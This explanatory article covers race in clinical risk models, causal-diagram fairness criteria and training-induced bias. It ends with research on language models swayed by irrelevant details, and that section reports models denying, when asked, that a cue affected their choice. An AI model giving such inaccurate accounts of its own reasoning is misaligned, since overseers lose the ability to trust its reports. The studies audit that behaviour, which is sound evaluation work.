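The blind formulas were badly wrong for some groups. They underestimated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. Yet nearly everyone got the same recommendation with or without race:

| Decision | Same recommendation | Benefit of blind formula, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from race, per 10,000 people |
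|---|---|---|---|
| Statins | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| CT scan for lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

One unit is the benefit of intervening for one person who needs it, before subtracting the intervention's downsides. For every 10,000 people, adding race to the statin formula therefore does as much good as treating two more people who need statins, with no downsides. This is about 0.5% more than the race-blind formula achieves. The percentage gain is largest for breast cancer, at about 4.5%, but only because the race-blind formula achieves so little there.

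Intervening is worth r − t and doing nothing is worth 0, so correcting a wrong recommendation gains the distance between the patient's true risk and the threshold. Suppose the threshold for a statin is 7.5%, a patient's true risk of heart disease is 8.5%, and the race-blind formula estimates it at 7%. Correcting that error gets the patient a statin, for a gain of 0.01. Correcting a larger error, such as an estimate of 15% for a true risk of 20%, gains nothing because the patient gets a statin either way.

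Dividing each gain in the table by the share of people whose recommendation changed gives the average distance from the threshold. It is about 1 percentage point for statins, 0.35 for lung scans and 0.16 for the breast cancer drugs.

Small errors in estimated risk cause disproportionately small losses. If a formula understates everyone's risk by δ, it wrongly denies treatment only to people whose true risk is between the treatment threshold t and t + δ, and their average loss is about δ/2. The number of people affected and the average loss both grow with δ, so the total loss grows roughly with δ², and halving the error removes about three-quarters of the loss.

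The gains were largest for the groups whose risk the race-blind formulas got most wrong: Black people for heart disease, Asian people for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer. No group gained more than 17 per 10,000. Among 50 million people, though, even an average gain of 2.0 per 10,000 is equivalent to 10,000 people getting treatment they need.

### Diabetes in Asian patients

The case for leaving race out is weaker in an earlier study of diabetes. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used data on about 18,000 Americans to predict diabetes from age and body mass index. Among Asian patients whose estimated risk was 1%, about 2% had the disease. The threshold for screening is about 1.5%, so the race-blind model would wrongly leave these patients unscreened.

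The study assumes that screening one person costs $100, including the patient's time, and that detecting a case is worth 70 times as much, or $7,000. Screening someone with a true risk of 2% then has an expected net benefit of 0.02 × $7,000 − $100 = $40.

| Group | Same recommendation | Average gain per person from using race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | about $8 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | 5 cents |
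| Black | 97% | 4 cents |

The 16% of Asian patients whose recommendation changed gained nearly $50 each. This gain barely shows in the average across all patients, $1.50, because Asian patients are a small share of the population. The model still made similar errors after the researchers added family history, waist measurement, income, health insurance and several other factors. Coots told Harvard Kennedy School that the project began partly as an attempt to predict diabetes accurately without race, which turned out to be very hard.

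### When there isn't enough treatment for everyone

These gains are small because the people affected are close to the point of indifference. Rationing can move the cut-off far from that point. Coots and colleagues imagine that only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter, can get statins. Statins are still worthwhile for anyone above 7.5%, so a patient with a true risk of 13% whose risk the blind formula estimates at 11% misses out on a gain of 5.5 percentage points. Under this rationing, using race gains Black patients about 80 per 10,000, on top of the 533 they get from the blind formula. In the diabetes study, a shortage that raised the screening cut-off to 6% would increase the gains for racial minorities about tenfold.

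The figure of 80 counts only Black patients, and if the supply of statins is fixed, each extra patient treated displaces another. Suppose the patient at 13% replaces one whose true risk is 11% but whom the blind formula had put at 13%. The second patient loses 3.5 points, so the two together gain only 2, the difference between their risks. The gap between 7.5% and 12% does not affect the total because the same number of people take statins either way. Much of the benefit to Black patients is therefore a transfer from patients at lower risk. The transfer still prevents more heart attacks and strokes than the blind formula would, and it helps a group with a higher risk of them.

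In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) see an ethical difference between using race to help a patient decide whether to take a statin and using it to decide who gets a donor organ, which everyone on the waiting list wants.

Using race does not always favour minorities when treatment is scarce. Older lung-function equations set a lower normal range for Black people, so the same reading looked less like disease in them. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* cites evidence that removing race from the equations may improve Black patients' access to lung transplants.

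### Should doctors use every fact that predicts disease?

The economist Charles Manski thinks doctors should consider race when assessing a patient's risk. In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, Manski (2022) concludes that leaving race out "would harm patients of all races". *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022) gives the proof, which applies Good's reasoning to a doctor choosing between two treatments. It also shows that the gain from an extra fact is the share of patients whose best treatment changes, multiplied by their average gain. Coots and colleagues in effect estimate the size of this gain, which Manski and colleagues prove can't be negative, so the two groups don't disagree about the mathematics.

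The claim about *all* races holds because each group gets the treatment that is best for its own average risk. But it assumes that one patient's care doesn't affect another's, which Manski says is often realistic for non-infectious diseases. That assumption isn't realistic under rationing, where the patient with an 11% risk loses a statin because the doctor learned everyone's race.

Some doctors object that race is a social category with no proven causal link to many diseases. Manski replies that prediction requires only a correlation. Doctors use a family history of breast cancer to predict risk without knowing how much of the correlation comes from relatives sharing genes and how much from their living in similar places.

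Manski and colleagues use a hypothetical drug to answer the objection that using race widens health disparities. The best dose is 4 for Black patients, which gives them a health score of 8, and 2 for White patients, which gives them a score of 10. Giving everyone a dose of 3.5 closes the gap, but only by reducing both scores to 7.75. Someone who cares enough about equality could accept that, though most patients probably wouldn't. In *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), Manski acknowledges that there is little evidence on how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce disparities.

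The same paper quotes a critic, Andrew Briggs, who concedes that the best decisions use every relevant fact but doubts that medicine can use race without bias. Other critics worry about effects outside the consultation. One says in The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine* that doctors set a "pernicious precedent" by encouraging people to think of race as real. Manski and Mullahy reply that doctors will need race only until they can measure what it stands for, such as exposure to pollution. A physician writing in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) describes dreading the software prompt to identify a patient as "Black, White, or other".

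The estimates from Coots and colleagues imply that even a small harm from asking about race could outweigh the benefit. Race improves the average statin decision by 0.0002, while the burden of taking a statin is 0.075 on the same scale. Asking about race isn't worthwhile if the question, together with any wider social harm, burdens the average patient more than 1/375 as much as taking a statin. For diabetes, the break-even point is about 1/67 of the burden of screening on average, and 1/13 for Asian patients. Doctors could reduce the harm by having the software calculate the risk for every race first and ask only when the answer could change the recommendation. That would spare most patients the question, but it wouldn't satisfy critics who object to the precedent.

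According to *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, the American Heart Association left race out of its newer heart-risk equations because people might take its inclusion to mean that racial differences in risk are genetic. The study's own model includes race because leaving it out would understate a typical Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points. But 36% of the Black patients in the study had a cardiovascular event within three years, so most were probably far enough above the usual threshold for statins that a 3-point error would seldom change the treatment decision.

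### What the estimates assume

Coots and colleagues assumed that the race-aware formulas were accurate. If they aren't, adding race can make decisions worse. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) tested equations for lung function, some with race and some without. When the equations also included height, adding race cut the average error for Asian people by 48% in a British dataset but raised it by 2% in an American one. For Hispanic people in the American data, whom the equations classed as "Other", adding race raised the error by 22%.

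The heart formula has versions only for Black and White patients and applies the White version to everyone else, so the study could not measure what doctors would gain from a formula fitted to Asian or Hispanic patients. The survey behind the breast cancer results didn't record family history, so the researchers assigned it at random, using the rates for each race.

They also assumed that every patient who needs treatment benefits equally. Differences in benefit by age probably matter little, because the aware and blind formulas correctly picked out people of nearly the same ages. Differences by race could matter more, because if the best threshold varies between groups, a doctor needs to know a patient's race to apply the right one, and knowing it is worth more than these estimates suggest. Benefits can also differ between groups that share a threshold. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis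 May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) describes two such groups, one of which has less to gain from correct treatment and less to lose from unnecessary treatment. A measure like the one Coots and colleagues use counts a correct decision equally in both groups, so it can favour a formula that does less good overall.

Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, criticise the framework for reducing care to a single choice. They modelled both whether to take a urine sample from a feverish child by catheter and whether to give antibiotics. They compared an old calculator that used race with a new one that used previous infections and the duration of the fever instead. Switching calculators changed the catheter decision for 34 of 112 Black children and 43 of 180 others. Average expected utility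 fell from 0.9504 to 0.9499, a difference well within chance. This agrees with Coots and colleagues' main finding, but the utilities were based on medical bills. A missed infection counted as the cost of another emergency visit and a course of antibiotics, with nothing added for the child's suffering.

In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping race in a model that helps women decide how often to have mammograms. When race was removed, the share of Black women rated at intermediate or high risk fell from 58.5% to 24.1%. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the share rated that way fell from 75.3% to 47.5%. The model's overall ability to rank women by risk hardly changed, so an engineer who checked only that would have missed these drops.

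These changes are much larger than the 2% to 5% that Coots and colleagues found, but they don't measure how much benefit the women would lose. The model rates a woman at intermediate or high risk if she is in the top quarter, whether or not that is where more frequent screening becomes worthwhile. If it is, reclassification makes little difference to many of the women, but if more frequent screening becomes worthwhile at a much lower risk, leaving out race could deprive many Black women of valuable screening.

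## How do protected attributes enter decisions through other data?

Doctors who leave race out of a formula still enter a patient's age, smoking history and other facts, some of which may be proxies for race. Researchers often use a diagram of causes and effects to work out whether these facts make a decision depend on race.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams in *Agent Incentives*. In these diagrams, each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from a cause to whatever it directly affects. One node is the agent's decision and another is its utility. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing.

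### A university that predicts grades

In their hypothetical example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The decision is the predicted grade, and the utility is its accuracy:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
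- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

An observation can improve the decision only if it provides information about the utility beyond what the agent's other observations provide. In the diagram, an open path must connect it to the utility. A path can follow arrows in either direction, and three patterns determine whether it is open:

- **Chain** (A → B → C): observing B blocks the path. Once you know a student's school, race provides no further information about the student's education.
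- **Fork** (A ← B → C): observing B blocks the path. If a disease causes both a rash and a fever, and you know a child has the disease, the rash provides no further information about the fever.
- **Collider** (A → B ← C): the path is blocked unless the agent observes B or something B affects. Burglars and earthquakes can both set off an alarm. They are unrelated, but once the alarm is ringing, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

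Clothing colour could help the vehicle interpret a camera that often misses people in dark clothes. Colour and the presence of a person both affect the camera's output, which makes the output a collider. Once the vehicle observes that output, colour can carry information about whether a person is there.

Two variables are "d-separated" if these rules block every path between them. An observation X cannot have value if

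X ⊥ U | D, O

where ⊥ means "is d-separated from", U is the utility that the decision can affect, D is the decision, and O is everything else the agent observes. Gender meets this condition, because its only path to accuracy runs through the predicted grade, which is D. The school doesn't, because its path through education and grade is open. To test race, which the university doesn't observe, add an arrow from race to the predicted grade and apply the same rules. The known school blocks the path through education, so race has no value to this predictor.

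Earlier researchers had shown that an observation is worthless if it meets this condition. Everitt and colleagues proved that no test based on the diagram alone can identify more worthless observations, because if a path stays open, some set of numbers fits the diagram and gives the observation value. In the simplest case, a coin toss starts the path, every variable along it copies the result, and the agent earns 1 for matching it. Seeing the result raises the agent's average earnings from 0.5 to 1.

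### Responding to race without observing it

Although race has no value once the school is known, the best predictions still depend on it. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a "response incentive" if every optimal policy responds to it. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is some value x of the variable X, and some set of background circumstances ε, for which

Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε)

where D(ε) is the decision the agent actually makes and Dₓ(ε) is the decision it would make if something set X to x. To check a diagram, delete the arrows into the decision from worthless observations. If a path of forward arrows still leads from the variable to the decision, a response incentive is possible. Deleting gender's arrow removes its only route. Race still has one, through the school.

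Suppose half the applicants belong to racial group A and half to group B, and each school's former students have an average university grade. These averages have a mean of 68 points for the schools group A attends and 62 for the schools group B attends, with a standard deviation of 4 in each group. Students' own grades vary around their school's average with a standard deviation of 10, whatever their race. The school's average is therefore the best prediction of a student's grade, and knowing the student's race cannot improve it.

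Suppose a student from group B attends a school averaging 66, which is 4 points above the group's mean. If race shifts every student's school average by the same 6 points, this student would have attended a school averaging 72 as a member of group A, and the predicted grade would have been 72 instead of 66. The prediction therefore violates counterfactual fairness, which *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed as a standard for machine learning. The calculation follows the paper's three steps: infer the student's other circumstances from the data, change the protected attribute, and recompute everything it affects.

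Kusner and colleagues show that a decision can violate counterfactual fairness for an attribute only if the attribute is a direct or indirect cause of the decision. A grade predictor that takes gender as an input could violate it for gender, but an optimal predictor need not. Every optimal predictor does violate it for race. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive.

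### Removing the school, or correcting for it

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the school from the inputs. With only gender left, the best prediction is 65 for everyone, which satisfies counterfactual fairness. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) rises from 10 points to about 11.2.

Removing the school also makes race useful for prediction. A predictor that knew race but not school would predict 68 or 62, depending on race, and reduce the typical error to about 10.8. Any new input correlated with race, such as a postcode, could reduce the error in part, and the prediction would respond to race again. Everitt and colleagues warn about such unanticipated correlations.

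In some datasets, protected attributes affect every available input. Kusner and colleagues studied 21,790 American law students and assumed that race and sex had affected both their entrance exam scores and their earlier grades. They estimated how far each student's results were above or below what race and sex would predict, and used these differences, in place of the raw results, to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every input. A model that left out only race and sex had a typical error of 0.894, but was still unfair by their standard.

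The same correction would work for the grade predictor. It would start from 65 and add the difference between a student's school and the mean for the student's group.

| Predictor | Typical error | Counterfactually fair by race? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses school | 10.0 | no |
| Uses neither school nor race | 11.2 | yes |
| Uses race only | 10.8 | no |
| Uses school, corrected for race | 10.4 | yes |

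The correction recovers much of the lost accuracy, but it requires the agent to know each student's race. For two students at the same school, which averages 66, it predicts 69 for the one in group B and 63 for the one in group A, although both can expect 66. A defender would say that the first student did better than race alone would predict and should get credit for that. The second student could reply that the university treated two people with identical prospects differently because of their race. Counterfactual fairness supports the defender's position, so anyone who thinks equal treatment means ignoring race will reject it here.

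### What the diagram leaves open

A diagram shows which effects are possible but not how large they are. If the two groups' schools differed by 0.06 points instead of 6, the diagram and the conclusion drawn from it would be the same, though the unfairness would be too small to notice. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) addresses size separately by measuring the value of information as a ratio.

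The fairness verdict also depends on whether the causal diagram has the right arrows. If lecturers marked group B more harshly, race would affect grades directly, and knowing a student's race would improve predictions even when the school was known. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) note that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ diagrams. They used an algorithm to infer many plausible diagrams from the same data and repeated the fairness check on each. On synthetic data, the evidence for discrimination depended on which arrows they had ruled out beforehand.

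Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, show that even with a correct causal diagram, data often determine only a range for how much a decision would have changed if a protected attribute had been different. Researchers also disagree about what it means to change someone's race. Kusner and colleagues treat such a change as shorthand for many more specific ones, some of which researchers can make, such as changing the name on a job application.

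The test in *Agent Incentives* covers a single decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends it to several decisions, provided the agent remembers the important information from earlier ones. If it doesn't, its past actions can still pass information to later decisions. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which an agent sees a coin at its first decision but not at its second, where it must match the coin. It can succeed every time if its first action copies the coin and it can see that action later. Similarly, if a lender's software saw applicants' race when sorting them into queues and saw only the queue when setting interest rates, the queue could pass on information about race. Deleting race from the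 second step would then not be enough to keep it from affecting the rates. Nobody has yet proved a test complete for all such cases.

### Are some paths fair?

Counterfactual fairness counts every influence of a protected attribute as unfair. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that some are harmless. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley rejected women more often than men because women more often applied to departments with low admission rates. Chiappa and Gillam don't consider this effect of gender unfair, since it came through the applicants' choice of department.

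Path-specific fairness requires only that a decision would have been the same if the protected attribute had been different along the unfair paths. The method estimates what each affected input would have been without the unfair influence and keeps the rest of its information. In a grade predictor, someone who accepts differences in schooling as a fair basis for prediction would leave the school input unchanged, while someone who blames those differences on segregation would correct it for the influence of race. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) notes that path-specific fairness leaves institutions to decide which paths are admissible.

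The same path can also serve different purposes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) compares two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students, while the other wants to admit fewer women and uses department as a proxy for gender. The path from gender to admission is the same in both cases, but only the second university would gain from learning applicants' gender.

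We can therefore ask whether the agent would benefit from knowing the attribute. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), a setup creates an incentive for unfairness only if a protected attribute has both value and a response incentive. The grade predictor creates no such incentive because race has no value once the school is known.

The paper's example shows why the combined test may be too lenient. A model predicts car accidents from a person's address and marital status. Race affects address, and address affects how many accidents officials record but not how many happen. Knowing race doesn't improve the prediction once the address is known, so the combined test finds no incentive for unfairness. Yet the model would give worse scores to people who live where officials keep fuller records.

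Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) make a more general criticism in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They prove that causal definitions of fairness, including the path-specific one, almost always lead to policies that are worse than some alternative in the view of everyone with preferences of a common kind. A college that obeyed such a definition would usually end up with fewer graduates and a less diverse class than it could have had. One prominent definition would require it to admit every applicant with the same probability, much as the grade predictor without the school predicts 65 for everyone. Someone who thinks each applicant has a right to fair treatment needn't give up that right for more graduates or a more diverse class. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who adopts these definitions to help disadvantaged groups.

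### Unfairness that training adds

In the examples so far, the attribute influences the decision because it influences the world. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) shows that training can also add a difference between groups or enlarge an existing one.

In one example, 80% of male job applicants have a maths degree and 20% have a statistics degree, while for women the proportions are reversed. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. If engineers train a model to predict "pass" or "fail" from the degree and reward it only for being right, its best policy is to predict a pass for every mathematician and a fail for every statistician. It then predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 60 points. If the model could instead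 report probabilities, and engineers scored them by squared error, the gap in its average predictions would be 1.2 points, the same as the gap in pass rates.

Leaving out the protected attribute can also create a gap between groups. In another example, half of the men and half of the women on a music course will pass the final exam. A model predicts the result from an earlier test, which all talented men but only 90% of talented women pass. Without gender as an input, the model gives men an average chance of 0.52 and women 0.48. With gender included, it learns that failing the early test is weaker evidence against a woman than against a man, and both averages become 0.50. Women who failed that test gain most, with their predictions rising from about 0.10 to 0.14. Women who passed lose slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903, because a pass is also weaker evidence of talent for a woman than for a man.

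Ashurst and colleagues prove that including the attribute always removes the incentive to widen the average gap, as long as the model is trying to predict the average outcome for people with the same inputs. But including the attribute doesn't help if the outcomes the model learns from are biased. Suppose human reviewers give maths and statistics degrees a score of 5 each, then add a point for men and subtract one for women. If 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, a model that sees only the degree will score maths at 5.6 and statistics at 4.4.

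This complicates the path-specific approach. The reviewers didn't prefer either degree, and the model penalises statistics only because more women study it. An auditor might still approve the path from gender through degree to score, because a degree is a reasonable thing to consider. Ashurst and colleagues recommend checking whether a path has a larger effect on the model's predictions than on the scores used to train it. Engineers could also include gender during training, so that the model attributes the difference to gender rather than the degree, and then score every applicant as if they had the same gender.

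To see how common the problem might be, Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models whose diagrams allowed training to widen a gap under right-or-wrong scoring. The gap widened by more than 0.01 in 20% of them. In another 1,000 models, with scoring that rewards accurate averages, it widened by that much in 16%. Random models may not resemble real data, but in most of these models the effect that the diagram allowed was absent or tiny.

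### Correlations that arise by chance

A learning system can also treat people differently because of a correlation that exists only in its training data. Suppose an agent learns from 400 past cases, half of which turned out well, and has 200 yes-or-no attributes for each person, none of them related to the outcome. A statistical test at the 5% level wrongly flags an irrelevant attribute one time in twenty, so about 10 of the 200 will look predictive. If the attributes are independent of each other, the chance that none will look predictive is about one in 28,500.

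Sensors that record more attributes add to these false leads. Another 50 irrelevant attributes would produce two or three more, and the number grows much faster if the agent considers combinations, such as a dark coat in the rain. There are 19,900 pairs among 200 attributes and 31,125 among 250, so the expected number of misleading pairs rises from about 1,000 to about 1,560. An ideal agent would lose nothing from the extra pairs because it would weigh each one by the evidence for it, but a system that relies on whatever fits its training data will act on some of the misleading ones.

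The errors are larger for small groups. If half of the 400 people have an irrelevant attribute, it passes the test only if it seems to change the rate of good outcomes by about 10 percentage points or more. If only 20 people have it, the apparent difference has to be more than 20 points. An agent can therefore learn, by chance, a large penalty or bonus for belonging to a minority. Collecting more cases makes the false leads smaller but doesn't reduce their number at the 5% level. With 40,000 cases, an irrelevant attribute that half the people share passes if the apparent difference is about 1 point or more.

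Engineers can catch most of these errors by testing the system on held-out data, the cases they set aside during training. Each of the 10 attributes that looked predictive has only a 1 in 20 chance of passing the same test on new cases, and on average half of those that pass will point in the opposite direction. The check becomes less reliable if engineers keep adjusting the system until it does well on the same held-out cases. It also won't rule out the high school in the grade example, because the school's correlation with race is real and will appear in new data too.

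The agent could also use a stricter test. Dividing the 5% significance level by 200 keeps the probability of any false lead at about 5% or less. But with 400 cases, an attribute that half the people share would then need an apparent effect of about 18 points to pass, so the agent would miss many smaller real effects.

Regularisation instead penalises a model for giving weight to its inputs. In simple cases, one version called the lasso shrinks every estimated effect by a fixed amount and sets effects smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 12 points, a chance effect of 10 points disappears and a real effect of 30 points shrinks to 18. Engineers usually choose the strength of the penalty by checking which setting best predicts held-out cases.

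Another version, ridge regression, penalises the sum of the squared weights. Dividing a weight between two correlated inputs therefore gives a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. Suppose the grade predictor has both school and race as inputs, scaled to the same spread, and the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights. Race doesn't improve the prediction once the school is known, but the predictor still gives it some weight, and predicts about 0.7 points more for a group A student than for a group B student at the same school.

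## Do AI models act on details that should not matter?

Engineers can inspect the few weights of a model like the grade predictor, but a large language model has billions, so researchers usually test its behaviour instead. They give the model a case, add or change only one detail, and see whether its choice changes. A detail with no bearing on the right action can only make a good choice worse, so a systematic change is a warning sign. Showing that the detail is irrelevant is often harder than detecting the change.

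### Unpleasant stories before clear-cut choices

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 30 short texts and 30 images, each set divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In one pleasant text, you wake up rested and read the newspaper over breakfast. In one unpleasant text, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a station. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from a duty. They put each text before a series of moral questions.

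Some of the questions came from a benchmark called MoralChoice. In its 687 clear-cut scenarios one action is plainly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. The table shows the average probability that each model chose the action that follows the relevant moral rule. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and more of them usually make it more capable.)

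| Model | No added text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of "over 30%", refers to Llama, whose rate fell by 29.7 percentage points. Neutral texts, such as one about brushing tangled hair after a party, lowered Llama's rate by 20 points on their own, so emotion explains less than a third of the fall. Emotion explains Qwen's results better, because only the unpleasant texts lowered its rate. GPT-4.1's rate fell by only 1.1 points, but its probability of breaking the rule rose from 0.18% to 1.25%.

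Images had less effect than texts. Shaw and colleagues tested images on two small models. Unpleasant images lowered the rate in clear-cut scenarios by 1.1 points for Gemma and 0.4 points for a version of Qwen that accepts images.

The models also judged 500 everyday actions by other people. Unpleasant texts raised Qwen's probability of answering "It's wrong" from 12% to 33%. GPT-4.1's answers shifted more here than on MoralChoice, and neutral texts had the largest effect, raising its probability from 29% to 35%. The third benchmark was 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. After unpleasant texts, all four models blamed both sides more often, as the researchers expected. But Qwen's probability of blaming only the person who wrote the post fell from 49% to 12%. That is the largest shift in the study, and it doesn't fit the idea that unpleasant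 texts make models harsher.

The texts were arguably relevant to the question on MoralChoice. Each story is about "you", and the question that follows is what you would do, so a model may be predicting the behaviour of someone who has just had a bad experience. Qwen did this explicitly when the researchers switched on reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, suggesting that "maybe the user is in a bad mood". Mood helps predict whether someone will help a stranger, but it has no bearing on whether they should. Reasoning reduced the shifts in clear-cut scenarios but did not remove them.

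Shaw and colleagues concede that what counts as morally irrelevant is partly subjective. They did not vary the position, strength or number of the texts, or test long conversations in which such texts build up.

### Pushing a choice in both directions

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups to save from death, for example five young people or six old people. The groups had one to ten members and differed in age, sex, wealth, nationality or handedness. They then added a short cue in favour of one group and, in a separate run, the same cue in favour of the other. Some cues stated the user's preference, some cited a survey, and some gave three examples of earlier choices. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, each with and without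 reasoning.

On average, a cue changed the choice rate by 15 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points when the researchers reran the same prompt. On two existing benchmarks, the average shift was 17.7 points for social stereotypes and 12.3 points for everyday dilemmas. Not all of these shifts are misresponses, since a user's preference can be a reason to choose one option, though a weak one when lives are at stake.

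Testing each cue in both directions revealed behaviour that is harder to justify. Without reasoning or a cue, GPT-5.2 saved the old group 42% of the time. That fell to 11% when the user preferred to save the young, but it also fell, to 26%, when the user preferred to save the old. Someone who tried only the first cue would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was following the user's wishes. About 18% of the statistically significant shifts in this task went against the cue. Without reasoning or a cue, Grok saved men and women about equally often. Telling it that it was a man changed nothing, but telling it that it was a woman made it save the women 99% of the time.

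The researchers also asked models afterwards whether anything in the prompt had influenced them. They sampled trials from cases where a cue had backfired, and in 78% of these the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. Some of these denials may be true, because a cue that moves the rate from 42% to 26% leaves most individual choices unchanged. Still, an engineer who wants to know whether a detail affects a model can't find out by asking it.

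Blandfort and colleagues tested whether models respond to a cue's content or merely to its presence by writing matching sentences with no bearing on the choice. For example, a relevant cue cited a survey in which people preferred saving one group, while the matching irrelevant cue cited a survey in which that group listened to more jazz. For DeepSeek and GPT-5.2, relevant cues had more than twice the effect of irrelevant ones. Llama without reasoning reacted strongly to both, and the jazz survey moved it more than the survey about saving people. On average, the jazz survey's effect would turn a 50% choice rate into about 95% without reasoning, but only about 52% with reasoning.

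The researchers then tried adding meaningless text with reasoning switched on, using either random characters before or after the question or the false sum "2 * 3 + 4/2 = 111". They ran 18 comparisons per model, so about one per model should look significant by chance. DeepSeek's choices did not change significantly in any comparison, and Llama's changed significantly in eight. GPT-5.2's changed significantly in three, all of which were choices between rich and poor people.

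After the false sum, GPT-5.2's preference for saving the poor fell by about 11%, and it chose the larger group about 93% of the time instead of 80%. Its choices improved if only the number of lives matters, but they may have become worse if poor people deserve some priority. On either view, the false sum should not have affected whom it chose to save.

Reasoning more than tripled the effect of one cue, the three examples, because models often treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule. The experiments also forced the models to choose between two groups, so the researchers removed the answer "unknown" from the stereotype benchmark. Blandfort and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence of how short cues affect forced choices, not as a measure of the models' values.

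### Reports and reviews that should not count

An agent that searches the web reads a lot that is unrelated to its task. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, tested whether reading such material changes decisions. They wrote 24 everyday choices for an organisation, each with a more cautious option, such as checking something once more or keeping extra supplies. Before each choice, the model read an account of either defects, delays or shortages, or things going well. Neither account changed the facts of the task. The table shows how often models chose the less cautious option.

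| Model | No account | After an account of failures | After an account of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 0.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41% | 0.7% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 20% | 65% |
| Average of eight models | 43% | 19% | 69% |

These shifts are much larger than GPT-4.1's on MoralChoice, but they are weaker evidence of error because none of the 24 choices has a uniquely correct answer. If two options are almost equally good, the probability that caution will help is close to the decision threshold, so even slight evidence can change an ideal agent's choice. For example, a story about shortages might be slight evidence that shortages happen.

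Zheng and colleagues therefore also set 24 shopping tasks, each with one right answer. The model had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. It was also shown reviews of features not on the list, such as packaging and appearance. In five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, these reviews more than doubled the probability of choosing the wrong product. The increase was 13.5 percentage points when the wrong product failed a requirement and 8.1 percentage points when it met them all but cost more.

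Positive and negative reviews had almost the same effect. Praise for the wrong product made the models 19.2 points more likely to choose it, and criticism made them 17.1 points more likely. The models seem to have favoured a product because the text drew attention to it, so deleting only the flattering reviews would not have solved the problem.

A third test used nine false claims about wind energy. Passages about unrelated everyday activities made all five open-weight models more likely to accept the claims, by 4 to 27 points depending on the claim. The increase was 14.2 points larger than for true statements on the same subject. Part of that gap may be because the models already accepted about 89% of the true statements, which left less room for an increase.

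Reasoning made the problem worse in Qwen3-32B, the only model Zheng and colleagues compared with and without reasoning. Its shift after accounts of success was 23.5 points larger with reasoning. The model would note that an account was limited evidence, then use it to justify its recommendation anyway.

### Patients who differ only in background

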